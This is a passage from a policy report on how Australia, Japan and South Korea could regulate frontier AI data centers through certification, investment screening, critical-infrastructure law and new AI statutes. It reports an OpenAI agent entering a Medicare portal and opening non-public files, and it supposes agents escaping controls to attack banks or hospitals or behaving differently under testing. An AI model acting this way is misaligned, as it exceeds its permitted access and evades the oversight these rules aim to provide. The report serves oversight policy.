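Certified companies would also have to agree, since their duties come from the deed they sign. Home Affairs already plans to move them to a new deed and could add such terms then.

The other option is a rule for buyers. Home Affairs could update the PSPF fairly quickly to require agencies to buy AI only from certified sites. A similar update in 2025 gave agencies until 31 October to remove every product on the government's Deny List, according to Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework*.

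The rule's effect depends on whether it covers the site that runs the model or the site where the developer trained it. If it covers the site that runs the model, it would extend the present requirement for PROTECTED files to less sensitive work, but training sites would stay outside it. Covering the training site instead would exclude nearly every leading model, because Home Affairs doesn't certify data centers in Ohio or Texas. A workable version would probably accept an independent assessor's report on every site that stores the model's weights, including sites abroad.

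### How much is the government's business worth?

Both Australian options work only if AI developers want federal customers enough to accept the conditions. One of the largest known contracts, Defence's top-secret cloud with AWS, is worth at least A$2 billion over ten years. The Western Downs site would cost A$32 billion. To recover that sum over ten years, before interest and running costs, it would have to earn 16 times the Defence contract's minimum value.

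Profit is a better measure than revenue of what a developer would give up. If agencies spent A$200 million a year on one developer's models and the developer kept 30% as profit, it would earn A$60 million a year. It would have reason to accept conditions that cost less than that. This amount could pay for more guards, regular audits and tighter access controls.

Delay would cost far more. If capital costs 8% a year, a finished A$32 billion campus loses about A$213 million a month while idle, which is more than three years of profit from the federal contract. An HCF assessment takes three to six months on average. A developer might agree to one during construction, but would probably give up the government's business rather than let an assessment delay the opening.

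These figures are hypothetical and leave out some of the value of a federal contract. State governments and banks might copy the federal rule, and a developer may want good relations with a government that also reviews its lease. However, ministers would find it hard to enforce a rule that denied agencies the best models. Federal purchasing power could probably get developers to adopt fairly cheap protections for the weights, but it is very unlikely to make them accept a government power to suspend training.

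### Japan: which changes need the Diet?

The ESPA divides decisions among ministers, the Cabinet and the Diet, so the route depends on how far the government wants to go:

| Change | Who decides | What it would reach |
|---|---|---|
| List AI models as critical facilities or components in existing sectors | The minister for each sector, by order | Developers that supply banks, grid companies and other designated operators |
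| Treat some cloud services as telecommunications | The Cabinet and the communications minister, by order | Possibly cloud companies that carry customers' communications |
| Add AI computing as a new sector | The Diet | Companies that run large clusters, whoever their customers are |
| Widen the test beyond outside disruption | The Diet | Theft, misuse and accidents |

A ministerial order would be the smallest change. The Financial Services Agency could, for example, add any AI model that approves bank transfers to the listed components. Banks would then have to name the model's developer in their filings and ask the developer about its precautions. The order would make it clearer when a bank must file, but a laboratory with no such customer would still have no duties.

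According to the Cabinet Secretariat's July 2026 papers, the Cabinet can only choose sectors from the list in the Act and can't create a new one by itself. The list includes telecommunications, which might cover some cloud services. But a laboratory that trains its own model on its own chips doesn't provide communications to anyone, so that category would leave out the most important sites.

Adding a sector through the Diet takes time. Port operators came under the screening 21 months after the cyberattack on the port of Nagoya, and the 2026 amendment allows up to 18 months to bring in hospitals. If the Diet added AI computing in mid-2027 and allowed the same period, the duties would begin around the end of 2028.

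The hospital plan is a useful model for deciding whom to designate. The health ministry will choose from 88 advanced hospitals, starting with at least one in each region and then at least one in each prefecture within about three years. A ministry could likewise begin with a few of the largest AI sites. It would need to choose the size threshold carefully, because the 500 MW threshold for power generators would exclude the Chiba campus, which would have up to 400 MW.

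The planned January 2027 bill on risky storage of personal data might offer a faster route. It would amend the ESPA itself, according to *日本擬對雲端服務等設安全認證制度* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News relaying a Nikkei report. If the Diet added the weights of the most capable models to the data covered, the power to halt risky storage would apply even to training sites with no Japanese customers. This is probably the smallest change to Japanese law that would have a real effect on frontier AI compute.

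The government's expert council preferred to leave technical secrets to export controls and unfair-competition law, so the government would have to explain why those laws are not enough. It could answer that they restrict transfers abroad and punish theft, but were not designed to set security standards for a data center before a theft happens.

### Can a test about outside disruption cover the model itself?

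Making AI computing a sector would not be enough unless the legal test also changed. Even if the Diet added the sector and a minister designated the company that ran the Chiba cluster, the current test would fit some dangers much better than others.

Sabotage from abroad would meet the test, but theft of the model's weights alone would not. If foreign thieves used the stolen model to attack Japan's power grid, the attack would come from abroad and disrupt a service, but it would run on the thieves' computers, so officials would struggle to argue that the equipment in Chiba was the means of attack.

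Misuse by a customer is a closer case. A criminal abroad might log in to the model at Chiba and use it to break into a Japanese bank. This would meet the Act's conditions that the attacker be outside Japan and that the cluster be the tool, but the Act also requires a link to the installation of the equipment or its outsourced maintenance. An ordinary customer account has no obvious link to either.

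The test fits worst if the model causes harm without anyone abroad directing it. An AI agent in Chiba that got past its controls and attacked a bank would be acting from inside Japan. The Act's purpose would also be a problem, because it is meant to keep services running. The safest response to a dangerous model may be to switch it off, and a minister who ordered that would be interrupting the service.

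The Diet could solve this by adding a separate test for large AI sites, such as whether theft, misuse or loss of control of a model would pose a serious risk to the public. In the American Chamber of Commerce in Japan's translation, the purpose clause in Article 1 refers to acts in the economy that harm the security of the state or its citizens. That wording is broad enough to cover theft and misuse, but it covers accidents less clearly. The government would also have to keep the test narrow. According to the Cabinet Secretariat, Onoda, the minister responsible for the Act, told an upper house committee in June 2026 that economic activity should in principle be free and restrictions should be the minimum necessary.

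### South Korea: AI rules from an intelligence agency

The NIS could add a chapter on AI to its draft cloud guideline or to the commentary it has promised for 2027. The chapter could specify how far providers must separate the GPUs that public bodies use, who may copy the weights on them and how soon the provider must report a theft. The chapter would cover the clusters that run models on public bodies' sensitive data. The National Assembly would not need to vote on these changes.

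The rules would stop there because the National Intelligence Service Act makes the agency responsible for preventing cyberattacks on central government, local governments and public institutions. The agency would need a new law to inspect a private tenant's cluster at Ulsan. The National Assembly would probably hesitate to pass one, because earlier proposals for a general cybersecurity law met objections that the agency would gain access to private networks.

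Foreign developers would also have reason to object to inspection by the NIS, an intelligence agency that collects other countries' secrets. The weights of a leading model are among the most valuable secrets a company can hold. An American laboratory might reasonably see an NIS inspector as someone it should keep out, and the US government might agree.

The agency has skills that a safety regulator would lack. It can judge whether a supplier has ties to a hostile government, whether known hackers are targeting a site, and whether the encryption and administrator accounts are secure. It might also be good at recognizing a model that could carry out serious cyberattacks. But it has no obvious expertise in testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Those tests require machine-learning researchers and time on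 the developer's chips.

The NIS's review method is also a poor fit. According to the former official who wrote in ZDNet Korea, the NIS assesses each case from written descriptions at a single point in time, but a developer may change its model the following week. He also reported that the security committee under the president's AI strategy body called the April 2026 reform the best option under current law, but not the final form. A later law could therefore leave network security with the NIS and have another body test models.

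### Features worth copying

A new rule could usefully borrow parts of the three regimes without changing the regimes themselves. One such part is Australia's system for changes of ownership, because a laboratory or data center can change hands long after officials have approved it. A host could likewise require an owner to agree in advance to ownership and control conditions, with a financial penalty for breaking them.

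The penalty would need a new basis, since the HCF ties it to the cost of moving agencies' data, which a frontier site may not hold. A host could use a share of the site's value instead. At 5%, the penalty for an unapproved sale of the A$7 billion Sydney site would be A$350 million, which is probably enough to make a buyer seek approval first. The rule should also count a transfer of the control plane as a change of control. Otherwise a company in another country could take over running the cluster without a change of owner.

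Japan's filing system is also worth copying, because its fixed deadlines give operators and officials a clear timetable. For AI sites, companies should file before they order chips, because Japan found that operators had often bought their equipment before officials saw the plan. Companies could make a second, shorter filing before an unusually large training run, since a site may open with modest work and later be used to train a much more capable model.

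The Japanese forms also cover every subcontractor involved in critical maintenance. At a frontier site, the same approach would identify the cloud company, the people who manage the cluster remotely, the firms that replace faulty chips and anyone who sublets computing time. A new rule should also require these companies to disclose their ultimate owners, which the Japanese forms do not. It should be more careful about nationality than the Japanese forms are. AI laboratories recruit researchers worldwide, so treating foreign staff as a warning sign would flag much of the workforce and give officials little useful information.

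Australia and South Korea both require annual checks, which are better than a single inspection but too slow for AI. The hypothetical 300 MW site described earlier could pass the old American reporting threshold in 19 days, so a whole training run could fall between two visits. The ZDNet Korea writer recommends copying FedRAMP 20x, which replaced 325 written controls with 56 measurable indicators for low-risk services and 61 for moderate-risk ones. In its second pilot, providers' systems had to verify at least 70% of the indicators automatically. Such data could show within minutes that someone had switched off the access log for the weights, but a host would still need inspections and staff vetting because the data couldn't show whether an authorized employee intended to steal the weights.

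### Would trade agreements stand in the way?

Australia and Japan both belong to the CPTPP, a trade agreement that also includes Canada and Singapore. Article 14.13 bars a member from requiring companies from other members to locate their servers on its territory as a condition of doing business there. It allows exceptions for legitimate public policy, as long as the restriction is no greater than necessary. The US–Japan Digital Trade Agreement, in force since January 2020, has a similar ban without that exception.

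These provisions concern orders to bring servers into a country, so host countries can still set security standards for sites that companies have already chosen to build there. Japan could require stronger protection at Chiba without breaking the provisions, but telling private Japanese firms to use only AI that runs in Japan might break them. Both agreements also exclude government procurement from their digital rules, so governments have more freedom to set purchasing rules like the HCF.

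Requiring access to the model may conflict with the US–Japan agreement, which generally bars either government from demanding source code, or the algorithms in it, as a condition for selling or using software. Regulators can still demand either one for a specific investigation or examination if they protect it from disclosure. The agreement doesn't mention model weights, which are produced by training rather than written by a programmer, so it is unclear whether the ban covers them. A host could avoid most of this uncertainty by letting testers query the model without giving them a copy.

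Rules on ownership need the most care. Under the CPTPP's investment chapter, a member country generally may not require a foreign-owned company to appoint senior managers of a particular nationality. A member may require a majority of local directors only if the investor keeps effective control. Members have listed exceptions to these rules. The chapter covers investors from other member countries, such as Singapore's Zerra DC. Australia's 2005 trade agreement with the United States has similar terms for American investors.

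All three hosts have also joined the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement. For the purchases it covers, the agreement bars governments from treating a locally established supplier worse because of its degree of foreign ownership. Requiring agencies to buy AI from well-guarded sites would therefore be easier to defend than requiring them to buy from locally owned ones.

Security exceptions would give the hosts more room. The CPTPP and the US–Japan agreement both let a government take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, which leaves much of the judgment to that government. Preventing the theft of a model that can carry out cyberattacks would plausibly qualify. A government's claim to the exception would be much weaker if its rule exempted domestic companies with equally capable models.

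South Korea's experience with its cloud rules suggests that a legal defense may not prevent a political dispute. The American think tank ITIF warned in 2025 that the harm from these rules would spread if South Korea applied similar ones to healthcare and education. American groups would probably object more strongly if a host country applied such rules to private AI sites, most of which would have American tenants.

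### Would developers go elsewhere?

A developer that dislikes one country's conditions can look for another host. Training is especially easy to move because it requires land, chips and power but doesn't have to happen near users. OpenAI's agreement to use data centers in Malaysia shows that the region has alternatives.

Governments are also trying to make data centers easier to build. In June 2026 Japan's regulatory reform council proposed easing the limits on data centers' lithium-ion batteries, which fire and building laws treat as hazardous materials, according to Nippon.com's *データセンター建設、基準緩和を* (2026). A ministry that wants more data centers will be reluctant to support a new review of them.

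The risk of relocation depends mostly on how much expense and delay the conditions add. Developers already have good reason to protect their model weights, so a reasonable security standard would add little to a multibillion-dollar budget, but a long or unpredictable review could drive them away. A host country could offset some of the burden by giving sites that meet its standard faster building approval or an earlier power connection, which may be worth more to a developer than the standard costs. The three countries could also agree on common conditions, so that a developer would gain nothing by moving from one to another, though it could still move to a country outside the agreement, such as Malaysia.

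### Who would do the checking, and for what purpose?

None of the three authorities was set up to assess AI laboratories. Japan's expert council reported that limits on staff numbers made it hard for ministries to hire specialists even for their own research on economic security. Jiji Press reported that the 2026 amendment creates a think tank at the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry. The council wanted it to pay competitive salaries, but the think tank will advise on policy and will have no inspectors.

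The shortage is easier to manage if the rule covers only a few sites. Japanese ministries handled 972 filings in less than a year, while even an optimistic count of frontier sites in Japan would probably be in the dozens. Reviewing each site would take much more expert attention than reviewing a bank's maintenance contract. The government could charge developers for accredited outside assessors, as South Korea does for cloud services, but it would still need enough experts of its own to notice a poor assessment.

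A deeper objection is that these rules are meant for security, not AI safety. Security officials look for hostile outsiders, so they check who owns a company, where its engineers come from and whether a foreign government could give it orders. An American laboratory with trusted owners and excellent guards could pass all these checks without having tested its model for dangerous abilities. If the host then called the site "certified", the public might believe officials had examined the model as well.

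Extending a security power to cover unreliable model behavior could also weaken that power. A company could challenge an order based on such behavior by citing the limits in Article 5 of the ESPA and arguing that security did not require the order. If officials relied on secret intelligence to justify such orders, outside researchers, who are often best able to find mistakes in the officials' reasoning, could not check it.

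The two purposes overlap in the protection of weights, because the theft of a dangerous model may also threaten the host's security. A host could therefore use a security rule in good faith to require guards, access controls, supplier checks and reports of theft. It would have a much weaker case for using the same rule to decide whether a model was safe to train or release.

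## Which other powers and new laws could set terms for frontier AI compute?

South Korea already places safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models, whoever their customers are. Australia plans a broader law of this kind for early 2027 but had not published a bill by early December 2026. For now, its federal government's main compulsory powers over private AI sites come from older laws on critical infrastructure and foreign investment. Japan screens foreign investment too, but its AI law has no penalties.

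### From voluntary expectations to a promised law

In 2025 the Australian government dropped its plan for an AI Act like the EU's and relied on existing laws and voluntary standards, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot* (2026). The government's *National AI Plan* (2025) followed on 2 December, with three goals: capturing the economic opportunity, spreading the benefits and keeping Australians safe. The first goal includes building new infrastructure and attracting foreign investment.

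In March 2026 the Australian Government published *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers*, which covers new and expanded data centers, including large AI computing sites. Mondaq's *Data Centre Projects In Australia* (2026) lists its five subjects: the national interest, energy, water, jobs, and research and local capability. On water, for example, the government asks operators to report their use openly and to build for droughts.

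The expectations create no legal duties, but federal agencies prioritize proposals that meet them, so a developer that ignores them can expect slower approvals. This gives the government influence over companies that want their chips running quickly, but only until it approves the site. The national-interest heading includes security, but none of the five headings covers how AI models behave.

On 15 July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the government would legislate national AI standards. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised that large data centers would have to underwrite new power supply, pay their full connection costs and cut their consumption when the grid needed it. They also promised a single set of rules for "large data centres and AI training". A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department began work on the standards that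 day. The ministers mentioned safety requirements but did not describe any, and said that in the coming weeks they would set out the government's consumer safety priorities for AI.

National Cabinet, where the prime minister meets the state and territory leaders, backed the plan on 26 August. Its statement referred to conditions "associated with delivering AI training". Mansour, Webb and colleagues (2026) could not tell what the phrase meant, but in *Nine governments, one rulebook* they warned technology companies that the conditions might extend beyond physical infrastructure.

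Mansour and colleagues expect governments to enforce the energy rules by refusing a grid connection to any data center that doesn't comply. The company that runs the transmission network in New South Wales already applies several of the proposed rules this way. A grid connection matters much more to an AI developer than an HCF certificate, because no frontier site can run without power. However, the threat of refusal is strongest before the site opens, and most of the danger from a model comes later.

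### What did the consultation paper propose?

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) consulted the public for three weeks, from 18 September to 9 October. PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), the consultation paper, argued that Australia could not afford to forgo data center investment but should accept it only on terms that worked for Australians. Mondaq (2026) summarizes its proposed size tiers:

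| Tier | Size | Proposed requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Below 30 MW | None |
| Middle | 30–100 MW | A baseline, still to be decided |
| Large | Above 100 MW, or a portfolio of 150 MW or more | Substantial duties on energy, water, community engagement and training |

A site's tier depends on its eventual grid connection. A campus that opens with 80 MW and plans to reach 200 MW would count as large from the start. The portfolio rule would cover a company with four 40 MW buildings. Western Downs is far above either threshold, but its developer did not yet know how the rules would apply, because the government was still deciding how to treat projects under way when the law begins. One option was to require a compliance plan for these projects during development.

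The paper dealt with AI training separately. Laboratories "authorised" to train at large scale in Australia might have to meet minimum safety and security expectations, including disclosing "reportable AI incidents" to the authorities. The government also asked what other information developers should provide, and how the conditions could keep up with the technology while giving companies certainty.

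The word "authorised" suggests that a laboratory would need permission to train, which would be a much stronger power than anything in the HCF. But the proposals Mondaq describes don't specify who would give permission, what test they would apply, or whether officials could withdraw it during a training run. The only specific duty Mondaq mentions is incident disclosure. PM&C's *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure* (2026) invited public comment mostly on energy, water, communities and jobs.

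The training conditions would need their own threshold, because electricity is a poor guide to how much training a site can do. At Naver's ratio, a site just under 30 MW could hold about 15,000 chips. Under the earlier assumptions about chip speed, those chips could pass the EU's notification threshold of 10^25 operations in about 19 days. A site too small for the energy rules could therefore train a model that European law treats as potentially dangerous.

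The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* called for compulsory incident reporting for the training and evaluation of high-risk AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). The duty would cover work "conducted in, or using infrastructure located in, Australia", which would include a developer that rents chips in Sydney and runs them from San Francisco. The Academy also proposed a levy on data centers, because hosting them does not by itself give a country AI expertise.

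### What does Australia have to offer?

Officials told a parliamentary inquiry on 18 September why they wanted frontier training in Australia. Abigail Bradshaw, head of the government's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), said it already had access to the most advanced models but depended on a digital connection to the United States, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026). She suggested that the government could require companies to let it test new models early. ASD was learning about escaped AI agents largely from the press and voluntary conversations.

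Copyright may give the government leverage over frontier AI companies. Jenna Priestley, an official in the Attorney-General's Department, told the inquiry that Australian copyright law was these companies' "key concern". Albanese had already ruled out a general copyright exception for AI training, so the government could offer companies a legal way to use Australian works if they accept safety conditions.

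*Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia*, an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, describes an exchange. A company would pay for a training permit, let rights holders opt out, meet the data center expectations and accept other national-interest conditions. In return, it would get legal certainty on copyright and help getting electricity sooner.

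A permit would attract only companies that want to train models in Australia. Anthropic plans only inference at Western Downs, so it might not need one. Competition from Japan would also limit what Australia could demand in return for a permit, because Japanese copyright law has broadly allowed machine learning on copyrighted works since 2019.

### The Medicare incident and the November plan

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an old portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and opened non-public files. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

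The government published its response on 10 November. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), frontier AI companies would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- publish safety and security frameworks; and
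- adapt as standards and rules change.

The ministers said the duties would apply to "all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia", according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. This is a big change from the September paper, which referred to laboratories that train in Australia. The November plan would bind developers even if they had trained their models overseas. A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute, a government body, would carry out the evaluations.

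The plan covers three of the six conditions that researchers and governments have proposed for frontier sites: protection of model weights, incident reporting and access for evaluators. It doesn't mention reporting of large training runs, identity checks on customers who rent compute, or a power to suspend work. The government might still give the regulator the power to suspend work when it drafts the bill.

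Piper Alderman points out that the government had not yet defined a frontier AI company, which it could do by the amount of computing, the model's abilities or the company's revenue. The government had also not said what counts as an incident or how quickly a company must report one. Without a definition of an incident, a company could describe an agent's strange behavior in training as a research result and report nothing.

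The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident, including one to consider changes to the criminal law. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the options included an offense for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. Unlike a fine for late reporting, such an offense would give a developer's managers a reason to act before anything goes wrong.

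### Licenses for data centers, and what had reached Parliament

A parliamentary committee on AI went further in its final report, which made 46 recommendations. It wanted evaluators to work inside frontier laboratories with "employee-like access", according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Laboratories that train abroad could meet the requirement through other countries' AI safety institutes. The committee also wanted Australian agencies to get early access to models trained in Australia. To encourage honest reporting, it recommended that regulators be barred from penalizing companies on the basis of their mandatory disclosures about possible unauthorized activity.

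The committee also proposed a license for large data centers. A license would put continuing rules on the building, so the government would keep its influence after the site was connected to power. But the committee was concerned with power, water and location, and it didn't specify who would need a license or who would issue it. If only the landlord needed one, the regulator would still have to rely on the lease to influence the AI developer.

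None of this was law by early December, and the government does not appear to have responded to the final report by then. One bill on advanced AI had reached Parliament, introduced on 7 September by Andrew Gee, an independent member. It would require some advanced AI systems to have a shutdown mechanism, let the government intervene in serious circumstances, and halt new AI data centers until Parliament had set safeguards. The House of Representatives had not scheduled further debate, according to the Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check* (2026). The bill has little chance of passing without government support.

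The United States will probably object to a strict law. When Australia passed an online safety law in November, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue, the American ambassador complained of "disproportionate compliance burdens" on American companies, according to WSOC-TV's *Australia passes online safety law*. If Washington disliked Australia's conditions, it could also act more directly by restricting which models American companies ran there. US export rules set the terms for using models such as Anthropic's Mythos 5 abroad, according to Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia’s AI Future* (2026).

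### The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act

The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 gives the government compulsory powers over some private data centers. As amended in 2024, it covers a facility used mainly to store or process customers' data if the operator knows that the facility serves government bodies or holds business-critical data for another critical infrastructure operator, such as a bank. The Act would not cover the 300 MW training site in the earlier example because it had no such customers.

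The Minister for Home Affairs could bring such a site under the Act without new legislation. The minister can add assets by making rules, which Parliament can strike down, or can declare a single asset privately if publicity would be a security risk. Either way, the asset must be critical to Australia's social or economic stability, its defense or its national security. A cluster that trains models for users abroad would be hard to describe that way, because nothing in Australia would stop working if it failed. It would be easier to argue that a site running models for ASD is critical.

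Once the Act covers a data center, the operator must register who owns and controls it, and run a risk management program for threats from hackers, staff, suppliers and physical hazards. The operator must also report a cyberattack within 12 hours if the attack significantly disrupts the service, and within 72 hours if the effect is smaller.

The minister can order an operator to do or stop doing something to remove a security risk, but only if ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, has given an adverse security assessment and the minister is satisfied that no other regulator could deal with the risk. In a serious cyberattack, the government can demand information or order the operator to act. As a last resort, it can have ASD take over the response.

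These rules protect the data center from attackers, so they work poorly against an attack launched from inside it. Suppose an AI agent escaped from a covered data center in Melbourne and broke into a hospital's network. The hospital would probably have to report the attack, but the data center might not have to, because its own service had kept running. The emergency powers look more useful because they can extend to other businesses in the Act's sectors when someone attacks a critical asset. The government could perhaps order the data center to cut the agent off.

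### Foreign-investment conditions

Australia's Treasurer can impose conditions on a foreign investor under the Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers Act 1975. Buying shares, starting a sensitive business or taking an interest in land, including a lease likely to last more than five years, can trigger a review. The size and type of the deal determine whether the investor must notify the Treasurer. The law binds the investor itself, which at Western Downs is Anthropic's subsidiary.

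The Treasurer can approve the deal, block it, or approve it on conditions needed to protect the national interest or national security. The Act doesn't list the permitted conditions, so the Treasurer could require a foreign AI developer to have the security of its model weights audited, or to report thefts and escaped agents, if national security justified it. Breaching a condition can lead to up to ten years in prison for an individual and heavy fines for the company. There is no public sign that the Treasurer has set AI safety conditions like these.

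Changes that took effect in January 2021 made the power last longer. The Treasurer can call in some deals for up to ten years if the investor never notified them. If a new security risk appears after approval, the Treasurer can add conditions in some circumstances or, as a last resort, order a sale. In principle, officials could reopen Anthropic's lease if the site later ran a much more dangerous model.

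The power still depends on an investment. A foreign laboratory that only buys computing time from a cloud company acquires neither shares nor land, so the Treasurer has nothing to review. An Australian laboratory would also fall outside the power. Because the government negotiates conditions privately, two developers with similar models could have different duties without either of them or the public knowing.

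### Japan: strict screening of investors, no penalties for AI developers

Japan screens foreign investment under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. Since 2020, a foreign investor has generally had to notify the government before buying 1% or more of a listed company in a designated sector, or any shares in an unlisted one. Designated sectors include software and information processing. Passive investors can often use an exemption.

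The investor normally waits 30 days, and officials can extend this to five months. They can recommend or order changes to the investment, or order the investor to abandon it. They usually settle concerns by asking the investor to add promises to its notice. The one well-known order to abandon a deal came in 2008, when the government stopped a British fund from raising its stake in the power company J-Power.

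At Chiba, RHAELM and Apollo would probably have to file if they bought shares in a Japanese company set up to run the campus. Dell would not have to file just for selling it servers. An American laboratory would probably have to file if it set up a Japanese subsidiary to run a cluster, but not if it rented the cluster from someone else. Japan's screening therefore has the same gap as Australia's.

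Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, covers developers that rent compute. Under the Act, companies that develop or use AI are expected to cooperate with government policy, and officials can study cases of harm and give companies guidance. It has no compute threshold and no penalties. Its provisions on large computing facilities direct the state to help build and share them.

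A foreign laboratory could ignore advice under this Act without breaking any specific rule. But informal pressure may have more effect in Japan than the Act's text suggests. Officials carrying out ESPA screening have persuaded operators to improve their security without any known formal order. A laboratory that needs grid connections and Japanese customers might also want to stay on good terms with the officials.

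### South Korea: a compute threshold and a small fine

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties for the largest models start at a total of 10^26 training operations, the same figure as in the revoked American order. Under the decree that sets this threshold, the duties also depend on how advanced a model is and how much it could affect people, so exceeding the threshold may not be enough to trigger them.

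The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The company that rents it computing power has none of these duties. The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects South Korean users or the South Korean market, so it can bind an American laboratory that trained its model in the United States.

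A foreign company without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it had at least 1 trillion won in total revenue in the previous year, 10 billion won in AI service revenue, or an average of 1 million South Korean users a day.

The Act may work less well for models still in training. It defines an AI developer as a company that develops and provides AI, so a laboratory at Ulsan might argue that it has no obligations until it releases the model. On that reading, the Act would not cover the months when an unreleased model could escape or be stolen. The Act also has no explicit standard for protecting model weights.

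The ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. But the maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A frontier laboratory could easily pay that, so the Act probably depends on the company's concern for its reputation and on the threat of stricter rules.

### How the powers compare

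The table asks the four questions from the start about each power. The last three rows are the certification and pre-screening regimes.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What triggers it | What the state can demand | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's AI standards (proposed) | Frontier developers, and large data centers | Operating in Australia, or the size of the site | Security, evaluation and incident reports, plus energy and water duties | "Significant penalties", amount undecided |
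| Australia's critical infrastructure law | The site's operator and, for some duties, its owners | Serving certain customers, or a minister's decision | A risk program, attack reports and emergency action | Fines, and possible prison for defying an emergency order |
| Australia's investment screening | The foreign investor or tenant | A purchase, a new business or a long lease | Conditions negotiated for each deal | A blocked deal, fines, prison or a forced sale |
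| Japan's investment screening | The foreign investor | A purchase of shares or similar investment | Changes to the investment | An order to abandon it, and criminal penalties |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Developers and business users of AI | No specific event | Cooperation | No penalty |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The developer | 10^26 operations, with other criteria | Risk management and reports | A fine of up to 30 million won |
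| Australia's HCF | The landlord or cloud provider that signs a deed | An application for a certificate | Ownership conditions, vetted staff and site security | Loss of the certificate, and a financial penalty |
| Japan's ESPA screening | The designated operator | New equipment or outsourced maintenance | Information about suppliers, and changes to the plan | A minister's order, then prison or a fine |
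| South Korea's cloud checks | The cloud provider | A sale to a public body | Local data and separate systems | No public-sector sales |

Only South Korea's law and Australia's proposed law, which are aimed at AI companies, would bind a developer that rents its computers, has no government or essential-service customers and can ignore official advice. They also cover the data-center building least. If the operator's guards let a thief reach the servers, a law that covers only developers would punish the developer for a failure it might not have been able to prevent. A site license could make the data-center operator responsible as well.

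### New law or old rules?

The strongest reason for a new law is that it can address the danger of untested models directly. Australia's Treasurer can ask for independent evaluation only by treating an untested model as a threat arising from an investment, whereas Parliament could require the evaluation by law. Parliament could also apply the same rule to Australian and foreign developers, which would be fairer and easier to defend in a trade dispute.

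A law would also let developers read their duties before choosing a site, and let the public judge whether those duties were strict enough. The conditions on Global Switch were secret, and outsiders still can't tell how well they worked.

Existing powers can be used now. Even if Australia's Parliament passes the standards early in 2027, the regulator will need time to hire staff and write detailed rules. The Australian Computer Society asked in November where the government would find people able to test the models, Information Age reported. Developers may sign leases and order chips in the meantime. The Treasurer could attach safety conditions to those leases at once and require the tenants to accept the later standards.

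But the temporary conditions could easily become permanent. A developer that negotiated weak terms in 2026 might argue in 2028 that the government had promised not to impose stricter ones, and officials who wanted the investment might agree. To avoid this, the Treasurer could give the conditions an end date, or say in the approval that the new law will replace them.

New law also carries more political risk. Belinda Dennett, who heads the industry group Data Centres Australia, said in July that whether the standards attracted or deterred investment would depend on the details. A government under pressure from developers and Washington could pass a law with vague duties and a fine as small as South Korea's. In that case, an investment condition backed by prison terms and a forced sale would protect the public better than the new law.
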